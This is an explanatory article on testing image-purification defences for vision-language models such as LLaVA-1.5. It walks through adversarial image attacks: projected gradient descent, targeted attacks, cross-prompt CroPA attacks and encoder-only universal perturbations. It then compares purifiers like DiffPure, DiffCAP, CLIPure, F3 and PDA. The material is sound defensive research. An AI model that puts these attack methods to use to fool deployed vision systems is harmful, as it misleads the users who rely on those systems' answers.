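# Evaluating image-denoising defences for vision-language models

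## How a denoiser is placed in front of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer written questions about pictures, which is called visual question answering (VQA). Like older image-recognition systems, they can be made to give wrong answers by someone who computes slight pixel changes that a person wouldn't notice. An image-denoising defence, or purifier, processes the picture before it reaches the model to try to remove those changes. Developers of purifiers usually report how much accuracy their method recovers on attacked pictures. That measure doesn't establish whether the model answers as well as it did on the original picture, which depends on how the pixels are processed into an answer.

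### From picture to answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that passes the encoder's output to the language model. LLaVA, an open model used in many purifier tests, is about the simplest example. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it by joining two existing networks, the language model Vicuna and the image encoder of CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with their captions.

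Suppose someone gives LLaVA a photograph and asks what colour the man's shirt is. The encoder cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each patch's pixel values into a vector (a list of numbers). It then runs the vectors through a stack of layers, where each vector takes in information from the others, so the vector for a patch of shirt also comes to hold some information about the man wearing it. In LLaVA-1.5, the version common in purifier tests, the image is 336 by 336 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14. This gives 24 × 24 patches and therefore 576 vectors, which is the figure *Visual Funnel* (2025) gives for the model.

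The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand. Its normal input consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector of a fixed length, and so LLaVA needs a projection that converts image features to that length. In the original version the projection is a single matrix W:

H = W · Z

Here Z stands for the encoder's features and H for the resulting "visual tokens". For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. The visual tokens and the tokens of the question enter the language model together, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens x₁, x₂ and so on:

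p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A vision-language model predicts each word of its answer from the image and the words before it. A disturbance in the visual tokens can therefore change the first word and, through it, every later word.

Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA with the CLIP encoder frozen, updating only the projection and the language model. This saves a lot of computation, but LLaVA inherits any flaw in the public encoder, and an attacker who downloads CLIP has a large part of the target model. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) describe this inheritance as the main vulnerability of such encoders, meaning that a perturbation crafted for an ordinary image classifier can also fool the encoder inside a larger model.

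Other models connect the image encoder to the language model differently. InstructBLIP condenses the image features using 32 learned queries, while the Flamingo family uses cross-attention to feed image features into the language model's layers. A purifier can be placed in front of any of these models in the same way, because both its input and its output are images.

### What the attacker changes

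An adversarial image is an image that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. If X is the original and δ the change, the model receives X + δ. The attacker has to keep δ small, and the perturbation budget ε fixes how small:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript p specifies how the size of the change is measured. Most purifier studies use p = ∞, which caps how much each pixel value can change. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 4. A person will hardly notice this, but a colour image of 336 by 336 pixels contains 338,688 such values, and the attacker can adjust all of them together.

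The attacker then needs a loss L, a number that says how badly the model's output F(X + δ) fits a given text. For a model like LLaVA the natural choice is the negative logarithm of the answer probability above. In an untargeted attack the aim is any departure from the true answer:

maximise over δ: L(F(X + δ), Y_true), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack the aim is one particular text of the attacker's choosing:

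minimise over δ: L(F(X + δ), Y_target), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

If a model is asked the colour of a yellow shirt, an untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, such as "blue", "green" or gibberish, whereas an attack targeting "blue" succeeds only when the model answers "blue". The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves the chosen goal, so what it measures depends on that goal.

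The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that helps the attack, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. This requires access to the model's internals. Attackers without that access can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target, or they can probe the target with many queries.

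In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 100 steps of an automated version of this procedure against LLaVA-1.5, then a stronger round on the images where the first attack had failed. On 500 images from VQAv2, a standard dataset of questions about everyday photographs, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 2.9% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and to zero at 4/255. This is a fixed attack because they computed the perturbations against the model alone, whereas an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the purifier.

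### How the answers get their score

People often disagree about what a picture shows, and the usual VQA score allows for it. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected ten answers to every question, each from a different person, and scored a model's answer by how many of the ten had given it:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Suppose six people call a shirt "white", two call it "tan", one says "off-white" and one says "cream". A model that answers "white" scores min(6/3, 1) = 1. "Tan" scores 2/3, "off-white" 1/3, and "grey" 0. Accuracy on a dataset is the average score over all questions. A purifier that leaves the shirt slightly yellow might lead the model to answer "tan" and lose a third of a point, while one that blurs the shirt into the wall behind it might make the model lose the whole point.

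The scoring program converts answers to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. It then gives credit only for an exact match, so a true answer written as a full sentence would score zero. Exact matching is workable because 89.32% of the human answers in the dataset are one word long. It is also why LLaVA-1.5's developers append the line "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to each test question. In their example, a model asked about a man's shirt replies with a full sentence without this line and "Yellow." with it.

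The score can be too strict or too lenient. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) notes that exact matching can reject "dog" where the key has "dogs". The score also gives full marks to both "yes" and "no" if the ten people split evenly between them. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) calculates that a system that says "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71% on those questions, where one would expect about 50%.

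Captions are longer and need other measures. The CIDEr score, from *CIDEr* (2014), measures how much a caption's phrases overlap with those in several human captions of the same image, giving more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset. Good models can score above 100, since the score is not a percentage. The CLIP score, introduced by Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues in *CLIPScore* (2021), needs no human captions. CLIP turns the image and the caption into one vector each, and the score rises with the similarity of the two vectors.

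The term "CLIP score" can also refer to the similarity between two texts. Fu and colleagues use it to compare a model's response with the text the attacker wanted, so a higher score is worse. MiniGPT-4 averaged 0.42 on unattacked images and 0.73 under a targeted attack.

### Ways of cleaning a picture

The oldest purifiers are ordinary image operations. JPEG compression discards much of the fine variation within small blocks of pixels, and shrinking a picture and enlarging it again averages neighbouring pixels together. An adversarial perturbation consists largely of such fine variation, so these operations can break it up in almost no time. They are also crude, and stronger attacks survive them. Fu and colleagues tried JPEG-DL, a trainable form of JPEG compression, in front of LLaVA-1.5 and measured 60.8% accuracy on attacked VQAv2 pictures at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but only 45.8%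 at 4/255.

Another approach is to add noise. An adversarial perturbation works through thousands of tiny changes that push the model in the same direction. Independent random changes, if they are much larger, drown out that push while leaving the image recognisable. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. The drawback for a model like LLaVA is that the encoder receives a grainy image of a kind that was rare in its training data.

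A denoising network can remove grain, and it can also be trained on pairs of attacked pictures and their originals to remove adversarial perturbations directly. In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing model that follows written instructions, on such pairs, with the instruction to remove the adversarial noise and keep the original details. Before fine-tuning, the editor's output was about as similar to the attacked pictures (0.48) as to the originals (0.50), measured on features from another model's encoder. Afterwards, its similarity was 0.34 to the attacked pictures and 0.84 to the originals. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that trained denoisers in general depend on the attacks in their training data and may do poorly against others.

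Diffusion models avoid this dependence. A diffusion model is a network that generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it little by little. It learns this from ordinary images to which its developers have added noise, and it needs no attacked images at all. (InstructPix2Pix is itself a diffusion model, so the method of Zhu and colleagues belongs partly here.)

### DiffPure, step by step

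DiffPure is the diffusion purifier that later studies most often compare against. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) designed it for image classifiers in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, before anyone put such a purifier in front of LLaVA. It runs the forward diffusion process only partway, adding enough noise to mask the adversarial perturbation, and then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

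The forward half is a single calculation. Time t runs from 0, the untouched picture, to 1, practically pure noise. To reach time t, DiffPure mixes the attacked picture x_adv with random noise z drawn from a standard normal distribution:

x(t) = √α(t) · x_adv + √(1 − α(t)) · z

The quantity α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds) starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as t grows, at a rate set by the noise schedule β. In a common schedule, β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. At t = 0.15, the value Nie and colleagues chose for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this schedule gives the picture a weight of √α = 0.89 and the noise a weight of √(1−α) = 0.46. By t = 0.5 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models usually use, an attack at 4/255 changes a pixel value by at most 0.031, which the mixing at t = 0.15 shrinks to 0.028. The typical noise on that pixel is about 16 times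 as large.

The reverse half takes many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates how to change the noisy picture to make it more like a plausible photograph. The procedure changes the picture slightly in that direction, adds a little fresh noise, and lowers t. When t reaches 0, the result passes to the vision-language model. Because both halves use random noise, two runs on the same attacked picture give slightly different results.

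The result depends on where the forward half stops, a point Nie and colleagues call t*. They prove that clean and attacked pictures become statistically harder to tell apart as noise accumulates (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions never rises with t), which favours adding more noise. At t* = 0, the output is the attacked picture. If t* is above zero but still too small, the perturbation stands out from the noise, and the denoiser may keep it in the finished picture as if it were detail.

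The argument against comes from the same mathematics. Nie and colleagues bound the distance between the purified picture and the original x:

‖purified − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ(t*)) − 1) · C₁ + γ(t*) · C₂

The bound holds with high probability. C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ(t*) grows with t*, so more noise loosens the bound. Intuitively, noise hides the picture's content along with the perturbation, starting with the smallest features, and the network then replaces what was lost with something plausible. Lettering may come back as different lettering, and with enough noise the network returns a convincing photograph of something else. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) contains the same warning that too much noise can remove the meaning of the example, while too little cannot remove the attack.

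Nie and colleagues saw both effects on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. As t* rose, accuracy on unattacked pictures fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked ones first rose and then fell. In one comparison, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy on attacked pictures from 77.4% to 81.4% and lowered it on unattacked pictures from 91.0% to 89.0%. The best setting also varied with the type of attack, which makes it hard to choose because a defender does not usually know the type in advance.

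Fu and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing the amount of noise separately for each picture. Their purifier, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps and compares an image encoder's output after each step with the previous one. Once two successive outputs are nearly the same (a cosine similarity of at least 0.96), it stops adding noise and starts denoising. DiffCAP usually adds less noise than DiffPure and takes less time, about 1.1 seconds per picture against 2.3 in their measurements.

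### What makes a purifier attractive, and how to judge one

The main alternative is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked images during training and teach the model to withstand them. This takes a lot of computation, must be repeated for each model, and tends to give narrow protection. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Nie and colleagues, a classifier trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel kept 49.0% accuracy against such attacks, but only 4.8% against one that shifts pixels around instead of recolouring them. With DiffPure in front of an ordinary classifier, the figures were 70.0% and 55.0%. Because a purifier doesn't change the model, the same one can be used with LLaVA and later with its successor, or with a commercial model whose internals are secret. Its drawbacks are the delay it adds and, in DiffPure's case, weakness against colour corruptions, which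 Nie and colleagues acknowledge.

The bound above does not guarantee that the purified image is closer to the original than the attacked image was, because its right-hand side is never smaller than ‖δ‖, the size of the attack. It only limits the harm that purification can do. Zhu and colleagues cite later theoretical work that makes this a criticism of DiffPure. Pixel distance is a poor way to judge a purifier in any case. The attacker's change is small but points in the most harmful direction available, while the denoiser's change may be much larger and affect nothing that anyone asks about. The denoiser may also blur one digit on a bus and leave the rest of the street intact. Similarity between encoder features is a somewhat better guide, but a reader cannot tell from a value of 0.84 whether the missing part was the sky or the digit.

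The purifier has no access to the question, which alone determines which parts of the picture matter. An evaluation therefore has to run the cleaned picture through the whole chain, including its conversion to visual tokens, and score the model's answer. Fu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 scored zero on VQAv2 pictures attacked at 4/255, and 66.0% when DiffPure cleaned them first. That is a large gain, but still 8.5 points below the 74.5% the model reached on the original pictures. Most of the shortfall seems to come from the cleaning itself, since unattacked pictures scored only 67.3% after passing through the same purifier.

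## Why question answering tests a denoiser differently from classification

A classifier gives each picture one label. If a denoiser smears the route number on a bus, the correct label is still "bus", so a classification test won't detect the loss. In VQA, someone may ask for that number, or whether the driver is wearing a hat, and the model has to write the answer instead of choosing from a fixed list. Many purifiers, including DiffPure, began as defences for classifiers. Good results on classification don't automatically carry over to VQA, and for one purifier they hardly did.

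### One summary vector, hundreds of patch vectors

CLIPure, a purifier from 2025, cleans CLIP's internal representation of an image rather than its pixels. CLIP's encoder produces one vector per patch and a class token, which is a single vector that summarises the whole image. CLIPure corrects only the class token. This is enough for classification, because CLIP turns each candidate label into a short caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the label whose caption vector is most similar to the class token. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no extra training on the labels.

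Fu and colleagues tested CLIPure and three other purifiers on both tasks. For classification, they used CalTech101, a set of object photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. For question answering, they used LLaVA-1.5 to answer questions from VQAv2. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| | CalTech101 | ImageNet-R | VQAv2 |
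|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, no purifier | 83.3 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| Attacked, no purifier | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacked, JPEG-DL | 33.4 | 16.4 | 45.8 |
| Attacked, DiffPure | 83.1 | 79.7 | 66.0 |
| Attacked, DiffCAP | 80.9 | 81.1 | 68.5 |
| Attacked, CLIPure | 80.1 | 84.6 | 2.1 |

CLIPure has the best score of the four on ImageNet-R and by far the worst on VQAv2. At the smaller budget of 2/255, it scored 80.8% and 85.4% on the two classification sets but 4.6% on VQAv2, where LLaVA with no purifier scored 2.9%. JPEG-DL shows the opposite pattern. Choosing CLIPure over JPEG-DL for its 68-point lead on ImageNet-R would mean scoring 44 points lower on VQAv2.

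The comparison isn't controlled, because the classification tests used a smaller version of CLIP than the one inside LLaVA, different pictures and a different attack. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain a drop from 84.6% to 2.1%. Fu and colleagues think the likely cause is that cleaning the class token doesn't clean the other vectors, which the language model uses to generate its text. They didn't test this directly, which they could have done by cleaning the patch vectors as well.

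There is some support for their explanation from the attacker's side. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, compared attacks aimed at the class token with attacks aimed at the patch vectors. They derive a limit on how much of a shift in the class token reaches the features that the language model receives, relative to an equally large shift in the patch vectors:

effect through class token / effect through patch vectors ≤ (3 + ε_V) / √n

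Here n is the number of patches and ε_V is much smaller than 1. With 256 patches the ratio is at most about 3/16, or 0.19, and with the 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5 it would be about 0.13. Their measurements also showed much smaller changes when they attacked the class token. This evidence comes from attacks rather than repairs, so it doesn't prove anything about CLIPure, but it does suggest that the summary and the patches are only loosely coupled.

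CLIPure's result with OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo, fits the explanation less well. CLIPure raised accuracy on attacked VQAv2 pictures from 0.0% to 17.5% at 4/255. Perhaps it disrupted the attack just enough for the model to give answers that can be guessed from the question alone.

DiffPure cleans the pixels, so it repairs every patch, but it too does better on classification than on question answering. It brought CalTech101 accuracy to within 0.2 points of the accuracy on the original images, but VQAv2 accuracy remained 8.5 points short. On TextVQA, where the questions are about text in the image, LLaVA reached 22.2%, compared with 37.1% on the originals. These results are what one would expect if denoising preserves the main object but damages smaller details that only some questions are about.

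### An answer can change and still be right

When an attack changes a classifier's correct label, the new label is wrong. In VQA, several answers to the same question can earn marks. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lamp post with a sign on it, for which the answer key accepts "light", "streetlight", "sign" and "light pole". An attack that changes the model's answer from "sign" to "light" therefore doesn't make it wrong.

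This happens often enough to affect scores. Zhang and colleagues attacked the model InstructBLIP on 1,000 question–image pairs from VQAv2. AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, changed 99.5% of the answers, but the VQA score fell from 75.95 to 15.66 out of 100 rather than to near zero. The 0.5% of answers that stayed the same could add at most half a point, so about 15 points came from changed answers. Some of these must have been acceptable alternatives like those for the lamp post. Others were presumably wrong before the attack and became right by accident, since the model had already lost about a quarter of the marks.

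### Repairing attention without restoring answers

A vision-language model combines the picture with a question, so a defender can look for the damage where the model combines them. To produce each new token, a language model computes an attention weight for every earlier token and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Zhang and colleagues looked at the weights that the first answer token gives to the visual tokens, which they call cross-modal attention. In InstructBLIP, each attention head in each layer assigns its own weight to each of the 32 visual tokens.

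They attacked the 1,000 pictures with the Carlini–Wagner method, which penalises large pixel changes but sets no fixed limit on them. The score dropped from 75.95 to 24.88, and the attention weights changed markedly. They then asked whether moving the weights back would also bring back the answers. For this experiment they used the original picture, which a real defender doesn't have, and took one step:

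purified = attacked − γ · sign(∇‖A(attacked) − A(original)‖₂)

A stands for the attention weights. The gradient ∇ gives the direction to change each pixel value to make the two sets of weights more different, and the minus sign reverses it. The step size γ is random, up to a chosen limit. With a limit of 32/255, the score rose to 45.89, recovering 41% of the points lost to the attack.

F3 is their attempt to do this without the original. They noticed that if they added random noise to an attacked picture, its attention moved slightly closer to that of the original. The noisy copy was no more use for answering questions, but it showed roughly which way to go. F3 therefore works as follows:

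1. Add random noise of up to 16/255 to the attacked picture.
2. Compute the model's attention for the attacked picture and for the noisy copy.
3. Find the pixel changes that would bring the first closer to the second.
4. Apply those changes to the attacked picture, with limits of up to 32/255, varying the step from pixel to pixel according to the gradient.

The result looks noisier than the attacked picture did. Unlike DiffPure, F3 makes no attempt to produce a clean photograph.

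| Picture given to InstructBLIP | Attention distance from original | VQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 75.95 |
| Attacked | 16.03 | 24.88 |
| Attacked, random noise up to 16/255 | 14.92 | 24.80 |
| Attacked, random noise up to 32/255 | 12.02 | 31.34 |
| Attacked, step towards original attention, up to 32/255 | 7.89 | 45.89 |
| Attacked, F3, up to 32/255 | 7.82 | 54.74 |

(The distance is a mean squared difference. Zhang and colleagues give 16.03 for attacked pictures in two tables and 10.31 in another. The higher figure is more plausible, because with 10.31 the smaller steps towards the original attention would have increased the distance while also improving the score.)

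Across the table, attention closer to the original goes with better answers, which Zhang and colleagues take as support for their approach. Individual rows fit this pattern less well. For example, noise of up to 16/255 reduced the distance from the original attention by 7% without improving the answers. F3 and the step towards the original attention ended up at practically the same distance, but their scores differ by almost nine points. A developer who measured only attention would have reported progress in the first case and almost no difference in the second.

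A plausible reason is that attention weights determine how much each visual token contributes, but the attack also changes what the tokens contain. If the token for a woman's blue dress now has the features of a green one, giving it the right weight makes the model more likely to answer "green". The distance is also averaged over all layers, heads and visual tokens, while a particular answer may depend on only a few of them.

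A classifier test also could not show that F3 has to purify the picture again for every new question. Its attention weights depend on the question as well as the picture. DiffPure cleans the picture once and uses the same output for every question.

### Where the damage enters

Most of the evidence suggests that the weak point in vision-language models is the image encoder. Zhang and colleagues, however, argue that purifiers which treat only the image neglect its interaction with the text, and that cross-modal attention may be a critical weak point. If they were right, that interaction would make VQA harder to defend, and a good purifier would need to take the question into account.

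Attackers don't need the question. The attack by Mei and colleagues uses only the encoder: it makes the patch vectors of the attacked picture as dissimilar as possible from those of the original, without any access to the language model, the question or the correct answer. With budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, they report that it reduced performance by up to 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on VQA. For the original LLaVA, whose projection is a single matrix W, they also prove that the damage must reach the language model:

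‖change in visual tokens‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖change in patch vectors‖

The smallest singular value σ_min(W) is the least by which W can stretch any input. As long as it is above zero, no change in the patch vectors can vanish on the way. (The proof doesn't cover the two-layer projection in LLaVA-1.5, though the attack works there as well.)

*Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses one fixed pattern for all pictures, again computed on the encoder alone. Adding it lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on VQAv2 from 80.0 to 0.3. The paper traces the damage mainly to value representations in the encoder's middle layers, which hold the information that attention adds up, rather than to the attention weights. This would help explain why repairing the weights in the language model recovers only part of the score.

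Results for defences are similar. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) replaced LLaVA's encoder with one whose developers had trained it on attacked image–text pairs. Under a strong attack at 8/255, average accuracy on four VQA datasets rose from zero to 25.9%. Training the projection and the language model on attacked pictures too added another 4.3 points. But when they trained a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder in the same way, accuracy under attack stayed at zero and accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. So training the language side can improve robustness, but only if the encoder is already robust.

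Zhang and colleagues' own comparison also favours treating the image. On InstructBLIP, DiffPure reached a score of 61.64 on attacked pictures and F3 reached 52.52, although F3 uses the question and DiffPure doesn't. (F3 is much faster, which is its main selling point.)

There is also an argument that a purifier does not need to be question-aware. If it restored every patch vector exactly, the language model would receive the same input as for the original picture and give the same answer to every question. The question matters only when the repair is incomplete, as it always is in practice. On this view, VQA is harder to defend than classification mainly because more of the picture has to be restored correctly.

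Text can make an attack less harmful. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, a 2023 study, reports that performance on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, dropped by only 8.10% under attacks that reduced the performance of the corresponding vision-only models by 99.73%. The written question supplied much of what the models needed. But the universal pattern reduced LLaVA-1.5's score on the same dataset from 73.4 to 0.7. Guessing without the picture would score far higher than 0.7, so LLaVA had probably stopped giving usable answers.

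### Whether an attack made for one question works on another

An attacker who computes a perturbation through the whole model has to choose a question, but users may then ask a different one about the same picture. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of whether an attack still works when the prompt changes, a property called cross-prompt transferability. The researchers tried to make OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP reply "unknown" to every prompt, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply matched exactly. Their prompts included questions specific to the picture, questions that would suit any picture, and requests for a label or a caption.

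A perturbation computed with a single prompt transferred poorly to others, even at the generous budget of 16/255. When Luo and colleagues computed it against several prompts at once, success rose clearly between one and five prompts and levelled off at about ten. Their own method, CroPA, gets further by working against an opponent:

minimise over δ, maximise over τ: L(F(X + δ, t + τ), Y_target)

In CroPA, the attacker adjusts the picture by δ to produce the target text, while a second procedure adjusts the prompt's vectors by τ to prevent it. A δ that produces the target text despite τ tends to work on a wider range of prompts. τ is used only to compute the attack, and the prompts at test time are ordinary. CroPA beat the simpler methods on all three models, but its success still varied a good deal with the target text. "Metaphor" was much easier to force than "not sure", even though "not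 sure" is a more natural reply.

Mei and colleagues found little sign that untargeted attacks spread easily between tasks. At 4/255, perturbations computed through the whole model for either captioning or VQA did little harm to the other task. This was so even though untargeted attacks have a less demanding goal than the targeted attacks above, which had to make a model say one exact phrase in response to many prompts.

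An attack on the encoder can affect the answer to any question about the image, because the patch vectors are the same whatever the question is. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) reported that attacks computed with the encoder alone work across tasks and across models that share the encoder.

To tell whether a purifier helped, a tester needs the undefended model's score for the same combination of attack and question. Suppose the attack targets "What colour is the shirt?" and the tester also asks "How many people are there?" If the undefended model still gets the second question right 70% of the time, a score of 70% after purification is no evidence that the purifier did anything.

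### Rewording and splitting the question

If attacks depend on the question, a defender might change the question instead of the image. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) does this in three stages. First, a text-only language model rewrites the question in five ways. It then splits each version into three simpler questions, each about a single visible fact, and the vision-language model answers all fifteen. Finally, the text-only model merges each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results decides the final answer.

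On VQAv2, an attack at 2/255 lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 86.2% to 44.5%, and PDA brought it back to 75.4%. An older defence that aggregates the answers to ten paraphrases of the question reached only 45.2%. So light rewording barely affects this attack, because a model that answers one phrasing wrongly mostly answers the others wrongly too.

The ablations make it less clear that the gain comes from splitting the question into simpler ones for which the attacker never optimised. In a separate comparison, where the undefended score was 47.2%, Xu and colleagues left out the splitting and reached 65.2% by having the vision-language model give a short reason with each answer and letting the text-only model judge the results. A version with only freer rewordings and a vote reached 58.4%. Its rewordings may replace "jeans or t-shirt" with "leg area or chest area", a much bigger change than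 a synonym.

The choice of text-only model can greatly affect accuracy. With the vision-language model Ovis2, accuracy under attack was 88.0% without any defence, 89.8% when the defence used GPT-4.1 mini as the text-only model, and 61.2% when it used Llama 3.1 8B. A tester therefore can't attribute the whole change in score to better use of the picture.

The larger doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. At 8/255, it still left the undefended LLaVA-1.5 with 39% on VQAv2, while Fu and colleagues reduced the same model to zero with half that budget. Xu and colleagues tried attacks that average over many rewordings of the question or many ways of splitting it, but these lowered PDA's accuracy only from 75% to 72% and 70% respectively. Averaging over both at once left it at 74%. An attack that takes more of the defence into account should do at least as much damage, so the optimisation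 probably missed stronger attacks.

Malik and colleagues give some reason to expect less from PDA under a stronger attack. They added either random text or warnings about adversarial changes to the prompts of an ordinary LLaVA, and captioning improved only marginally at 8/255. They didn't paraphrase or split questions, so their result doesn't refute PDA.

Cleaning the image achieved much of the same gain against the weaker attack. In Xu and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression alone raised accuracy from 45% to 68%, and random image changes raised it to 70%. Combining the random changes with PDA raised it to 80%, so the two approaches seem to correct partly different errors.

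### What a test should vary

A purifier test for VQA should include more than one kind of attack. An attack computed for a single question tests the case where the attacker knows what the user will ask. If the attacker doesn't know, the relevant test is an attack on the encoder, which also takes less compute because one perturbation per picture can be reused for every question. Mei and colleagues report that it is eight times faster than the strong whole-model attack. CroPA-style attacks fall between these two.

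For each attacked picture, the tester can ask the attacker's question, a substantially reworded version of it, and a few questions about other details. *Revisiting CroPA*, a reproducibility study from 2025, partly does this by reporting success separately for general questions, picture-specific questions, classification and captioning. In its tests across models, the attacker aims for a particular text but any incorrect output counts as a success, so the figures don't show how often the attacker got that text.

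Results also need a breakdown by question type. In the VQAv2 sample of Zhang and colleagues, 38.4% of the questions have yes-or-no answers, 14.0% have numerical answers, and 47.6% have other answers. If a purifier makes small objects hard to count and accuracy on number questions falls from 50% to 25%, that alone lowers the overall score by 3.5 points, which a reader could easily mistake for a small loss across all question types.

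Finally, asking one question per picture does not show whether the picture is usable again. With DiffPure, LLaVA-1.5 kept about 89% of its original VQAv2 accuracy at 4/255. For illustration, this can be treated as an 89% chance that any given answer stays correct. If the failures are all on the same 11% of pictures, the other 89% will still support five correct answers out of five. If the failures are independent, only 0.89⁵, or about 56%, of pictures will. A test with one question per picture gives 89% in both cases.

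## Tests with attacks fixed in advance

Most tests of purifiers use a fixed attack. The tester attacks the undefended model, saves the resulting pictures, and only then brings in the purifier:

1. Ask the model questions about the original pictures and score its answers.
2. Compute an adversarial version of each picture against the model alone, save it, and ask the same questions again.
3. Run the saved pictures through the purifier and ask again.
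4. Run the original pictures through the purifier and ask again.

Generating the attacks takes a lot of compute, but with this design the tester does it only once and can then try any number of purifiers on the saved pictures. Every purifier is also tested against the same perturbations. The drawback is that the attacker cannot tailor the attacks to any of the purifiers.

### Four scores and a recovery share

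Each round of questions gives one score:

| | No purifier | With purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | A, clean accuracy | C, purified clean accuracy |
| Attacked pictures | B, attacked accuracy | D, purified attacked accuracy |

Developers usually emphasise the rise from B to D. How impressive that rise is depends on how much accuracy the attack destroyed, so it helps to express it as a share of the loss:

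recovery share = (D − B) / (A − B)

If A is 80%, B is 20% and D is 65%, the attack lowered accuracy by 60 points and the purifier restored 45 of them, a recovery share of 75%. A share of zero means that the purifier restored none of the lost accuracy, and 100% means that overall accuracy returned to its original level.

C isn't in the formula, but it helps to explain a shortfall:

A − D = (A − C) + (C − D)

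A − C is the number of points lost by purifying unattacked pictures, and C − D is the number still lost to the attack after purification. If C is 70% in the example, purification accounts for 10 of the 15 lost points and what remains of the attack accounts for 5. A developer needs to know which loss is larger, because adding more noise usually removes more of the attack but also damages the picture more. The split is approximate because a purifier may damage an attacked picture more or less than it damages the original.

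### Choosing how much noise to add

DiffCAP, the purifier that chooses the amount of noise separately for each picture, has unusually complete results of this kind. It relies on adversarial perturbations being fragile. The encoder's output should change a lot from step to step while noise is breaking up a perturbation, and much less once the perturbation has lost its effect. Fu and colleagues support this with theorems about the diffusion process. At each step, DiffCAP advances the diffusion time t by 0.01 and computes the picture's embedding, the vector a CLIP encoder produces for the whole picture. It stops adding noise once two successive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96.

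The threshold of 0.96 comes from a calibration on 100 pairs of pictures, each an original and its attacked version. Fu and colleagues add noise to all 200 pictures in parallel. After each step, they compute the similarity between each picture's embedding and its embedding before that step, which gives 100 similarities for the originals and 100 for the attacked versions. The two sets differ at first, and the calibration stops once they are statistically indistinguishable. The average of the originals' 100 similarities at that point becomes the threshold. The calibration takes about 3.4 seconds and needs to be done only once.

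The calibration pairs came from the same datasets as the test pictures, which could give DiffCAP an unfair advantage. The advantage can't be large, because the threshold barely depends on which pairs are used. It stayed at 0.958 ± 0.003 with 100, 200 or 300 pairs and three different random samples, and calibrating on colour photographs or on black-and-white sketches gave 0.95 and 0.97. More questionably, in the tests at budgets above 4/255 only, Fu and colleagues required DiffCAP to reach at least t = 0.04 before stopping. At t = 0.04, the typical noise on a pixel value is about 0.14 on the scale from −1 to 1, roughly twice the largest change that an attack at 8/255 can make. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's budget and so wouldn't know when to apply this minimum.

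It is also unclear whether the stopping rule detects attacks. The encoder that decides when to stop is a small version of CLIP, while the attacker computed the perturbation against the larger one inside LLaVA, so the perturbation may barely affect the small one. The rule may mostly be choosing an amount of noise that suits each picture's content. That would still be useful, but DiffCAP would then work for a different reason.

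On VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5 scored 74.5% on the original pictures (A) and 0.0% on pictures attacked at 4/255 (B). The table compares four defences on this test.

| | C | D | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCAP | 70.3 | 68.5 | 92% |
| DiffPure | 67.3 | 66.0 | 89% |
| JPEG-DL | 68.8 | 45.8 | 61% |
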